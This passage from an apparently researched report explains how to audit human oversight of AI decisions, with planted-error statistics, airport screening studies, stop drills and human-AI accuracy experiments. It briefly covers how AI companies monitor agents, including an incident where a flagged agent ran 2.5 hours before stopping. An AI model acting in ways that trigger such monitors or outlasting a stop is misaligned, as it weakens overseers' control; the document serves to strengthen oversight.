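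Some decisions have no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to prove that the machine unduly influenced a supervisor. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the provider and the employer may define fairness differently. An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by planting errors that everyone would recognise on inspection, such as a reference that belongs to another applicant.

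The number of planted errors determines how much the auditor can conclude. The table below gives 95% intervals in the first two rows and 95% lower limits in the last two.

| Result | Share caught | True share it is compatible with |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| 180 of 300 | 60% | 54% to 65% |
| 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% or more |
| 300 of 300 | 100% | 99% or more |

Reviewers who catch every planted error in a test may still miss other errors. If they miss a share *m* of all errors, the chance that they catch all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5%, they would still catch all 60 of 60 planted errors in about one test in twenty. After a perfect score, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is about 1% for 300 planted errors.

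Colonel Meyer's authorisation is based on about 22 expected errors a week and the assumption that reviewers might catch half. If they catch 18 of 30 planted errors, that assumption is plausible, but given the uncertainty in that result, about 5 to 13 errors a week could still reach the officer who orders strikes. The colonel has to decide whether 13 a week would be acceptable.

Testing slow, careful work takes a long time. If 8% of the test cases are wrong, as in the brigade's own check, the auditor needs 375 cases to include 30 errors. At the brigade's proper pace of 24 cases a day, that takes about 16 working days. Including 300 errors would take more than 150 working days. The brigade can therefore find out whether its reviewers are poor, but it would have difficulty proving that they are excellent.

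These calculations also assume that the planted errors differ from one another. Thirty versions of the same error about a milk lorry would show little about how reviewers handle other kinds of error.

### What airports have learned

Many airports test baggage screeners during live work by planting images of weapons. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report the weapon, the software reveals that it was a test, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image. Screeners know these tests take place but not which bags will be used.

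Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software added an image of a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

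Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected images. A screener whose image score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. Image scores therefore help an airport tell strong screeners from weak ones, but they overstate how many real weapons the screeners would find. Earlier research at another airport found that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, which may make them easier to spot.

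Scores on the images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. The tests also became less useful for comparing screeners as more of them approached a perfect score. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average score nears 90%.

They also calculated that about 100 images are enough for a rough comparison of individuals, provided the images are hard enough. An airport that uses the scores to order retraining needs more than 200 on average. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a screener sees 100 test images in about 3,400 bags. At the same rate, a brigade reviewer who judges 12 lorries a day would need more than a year to see 100. Thirty planted errors may reveal a weak team, but an organisation shouldn't use them to rank or punish the team's members.

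Test data can also show when supervisors need a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes, and detection then fell faster as the shift continued. An auditor should plant errors throughout a shift.

The airport system did not record actual false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could measure the share of threats caught but not the share of alarms that were correct.

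### Why test scores are often too high

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planted-error tests tend to overstate how well reviewers detect real problems, because people behave differently when they think someone is testing them. An organisation can tell staff that it runs tests without saying when, but some staff will still recognise a test case.

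Errors are also usually more common in a test than at work. In a simulated baggage search cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors when one case in twelve is wrong may catch a much smaller share when one in 500 is.

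Planting more errors doesn't necessarily solve this. In their experiments, Chen and Howe planted enough targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic experiment, participants found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target, but not clearly better at recognising one. An auditor who counted only the errors caught would have mistaken this change for better judgment. These were small laboratory studies with simplified images.

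An auditor can plant only the errors they think of, so some should come from real accidents. In some test cases, the decisive evidence should be missing from the screen but available in the full file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends changing test cases regularly and keeping them secret, because anyone who learns them can prepare for them.

Nobody should plant errors in live weapons use. A screener who misses a projected gun lets nothing dangerous through, but a reviewer who misses a planted target could send a missile towards a real lorry if the safeguard meant to cancel the strike fails. Armed forces should instead use recorded or simulated cases on equipment with no connection to a weapon. Reviewers will know that nobody can die, but the auditor can make the test more realistic by giving them their usual desks, shifts and workload.

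A benefits office can run tests in its normal queue if the claimants are invented and the payment system can't act on their cases. It must also make sure that the tests don't make real claimants wait longer.

### Timing a stop

The auditor should measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the system has stopped and is in a safe state. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed and Pistillo and colleagues describe, the company's monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the agent's run did not end until 2.5 hours after that. A company that measured only how quickly someone looked at the alarm would have missed this delay and counted the response as very fast.

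Recording each stage separately shows where the delay is. In the OpenAI case, hiring more people to watch for alarms would have saved at most three minutes. Whoever runs the drill needs to know what happened in the other two and a half hours, such as whether the reviewer was investigating, waiting for permission or unable to find the right command.

Each system needs several unannounced drills under different conditions, such as a shift change, a broken link or two alarms at once. The auditor can compare the slowest response times with the system's time budget. Even after twenty successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be about 14%, so the organisation should keep running drills.

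The test should also include a surge of alarms. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 alarms would take years to clear at about 50 a week, though they acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency. A drill with 200 alarms in an afternoon would show how much faster it can work.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the supervisor

The last step is to check whether the supervisor improves the results. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An auditor can give the same cases, with known answers, to the machine alone, to people alone, and to people who see the machine's recommendations.

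The suspicious supervisor in the earlier table shows why the comparison must include the machine alone. Without a supervisor, the machine makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. This supervisor catches 45 of them and misses five, but also wrongly rejects 155 sound recommendations, for a total of 160 mistakes. The supervisor is still worth having if an uncaught error does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a wrong rejection (155/45). That is probably true of a strike on a family's lorry but may not be true of a film recommendation.

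Once a system is in use, the organisation can save each recommendation alongside the supervisor's final decision, then ask independent experts to judge a random sample without knowing which was which. This provides a comparison without letting the system detain or kill people unsupervised. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discovered each defect during review, after review but before use, or only after use. If most defects are discovered only after use, the review is not catching enough of them.

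The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many mistakes were made. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not appeal because they don't know how or fear the consequences. A benefits office that receives ten appeals may have made far more than ten mistakes.

### How supervisors have performed

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

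On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. An organisation that compares its assisted staff only with unassisted staff could therefore report an improvement even if the assisted staff made the AI's decisions worse.

People and AI together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people usually lowered its performance. In one set of experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. For pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

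AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so human involvement may now lower average accuracy on more tasks. A supervisor who makes a few more routine mistakes may still be worth keeping if they prevent a rare disaster, but the organisation needs evidence that they do.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

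One group of professionals had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the AI's marks for each characteristic.

The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still changed the results, although the number of overrides would have suggested that the professionals were thinking for themselves. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, whereas those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

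Some overrides also made the results less fair, because participants rejected the fair AI's advice in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred. However, following either AI every time would have earned most participants more money, so some may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. In later interviews, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance, monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

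An auditor can test for this kind of bias by sending the same application to different reviewers, sometimes under a man's name and sometimes under a woman's, and comparing the decisions. A planted error in a single file would not reveal it.

Newer experiments have deliberately planted errors. Wrong advice clearly lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Anthropic's study was large enough to estimate that its testers stop between about 12% and 16% of dangerous commands. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The researchers want the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

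No one has published such a test of the human reviewers behind AI companies' automated monitors. Outside testers have planted failures to see what the monitors themselves miss, according to Pistillo and colleagues, whose employer, Apollo Research, tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

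### What the laboratory cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from simplified tasks with known answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight relies mainly on theory or on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and is disconnected from what supervisors do at work. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI.

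Real supervision could be better or worse than the experiments suggest. Participants usually lack the extra sources of information that helped child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, and they may lack professional experience. But they also rarely face an impatient commander or a backlog, and their careers don't suffer when they refuse a recommendation. A one-hour experiment also can't show how supervisors behave after approving 10,000 correct recommendations.

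Experiments can show how supervision fails and which remedies are worth trying, but not what share of errors a particular office will catch. An organisation has to measure that with its own staff, system and workload, and measure it again when any of them changes.

### Warning signs in the records

Between full tests, an auditor can check ordinary records for signs that control is failing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* pairs each condition for effective review with something measurable, such as the time reviewers take compared with the time they have. The table below does the same for the conditions for meaningful human control, using invented figures. Each sign may have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof of failure.

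| Warning sign | What it looks like in the records | Condition it points to | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the decision | Approvals under "duty officer" or a shared login | A named decision | Who chose the threshold, and who answers for the total harm |
| No objections | No overrides in 1,000 cases, though 5% of recommendations are wrong | Time, training or power to refuse | Share of planted errors caught; what happened to the last person who refused |
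| Overrides that match a target | Every reviewer overrides exactly 5% each month | Power to refuse freely | Whether managers set a quota; how many overrides were right |
| Refusals that don't last | A superior reversed 14 of 15 overrides | Power to refuse | Written reasons for each reversal, and who gave them |
| Approval in seconds | Median review of 8 seconds for a 30-minute check | Time | Queue length, staffing and which checks reviewers skip |
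| Fewer objections late in the shift | Overrides fall from 6% in the first hour to 1% in the last | Time and rest | Planted errors at different hours |
| Unopened evidence | Reviewers read the summary but open the video in 3 of 100 cases | Information | Whether the link works; whether reviewers can state the age of the key evidence |
| Errors discovered only after use | Outsiders report 9 of 10 known mistakes | Sight of discarded evidence | Replay the cases with the screen, then with the full file |
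| One group loses more often | Reviewers override recommendations to hire women twice as often as those to hire men | Training and fair guidance | Identical applications under different names |
| An untested stop | No drill for a year, or times that end when someone opens the alarm | Power to stop | An unannounced drill, timed until the system is safe |
| Test scores too good to believe | Reviewers catch 98% of planted errors, but serious mistakes keep reaching the public | A valid test | New test cases based on those mistakes |
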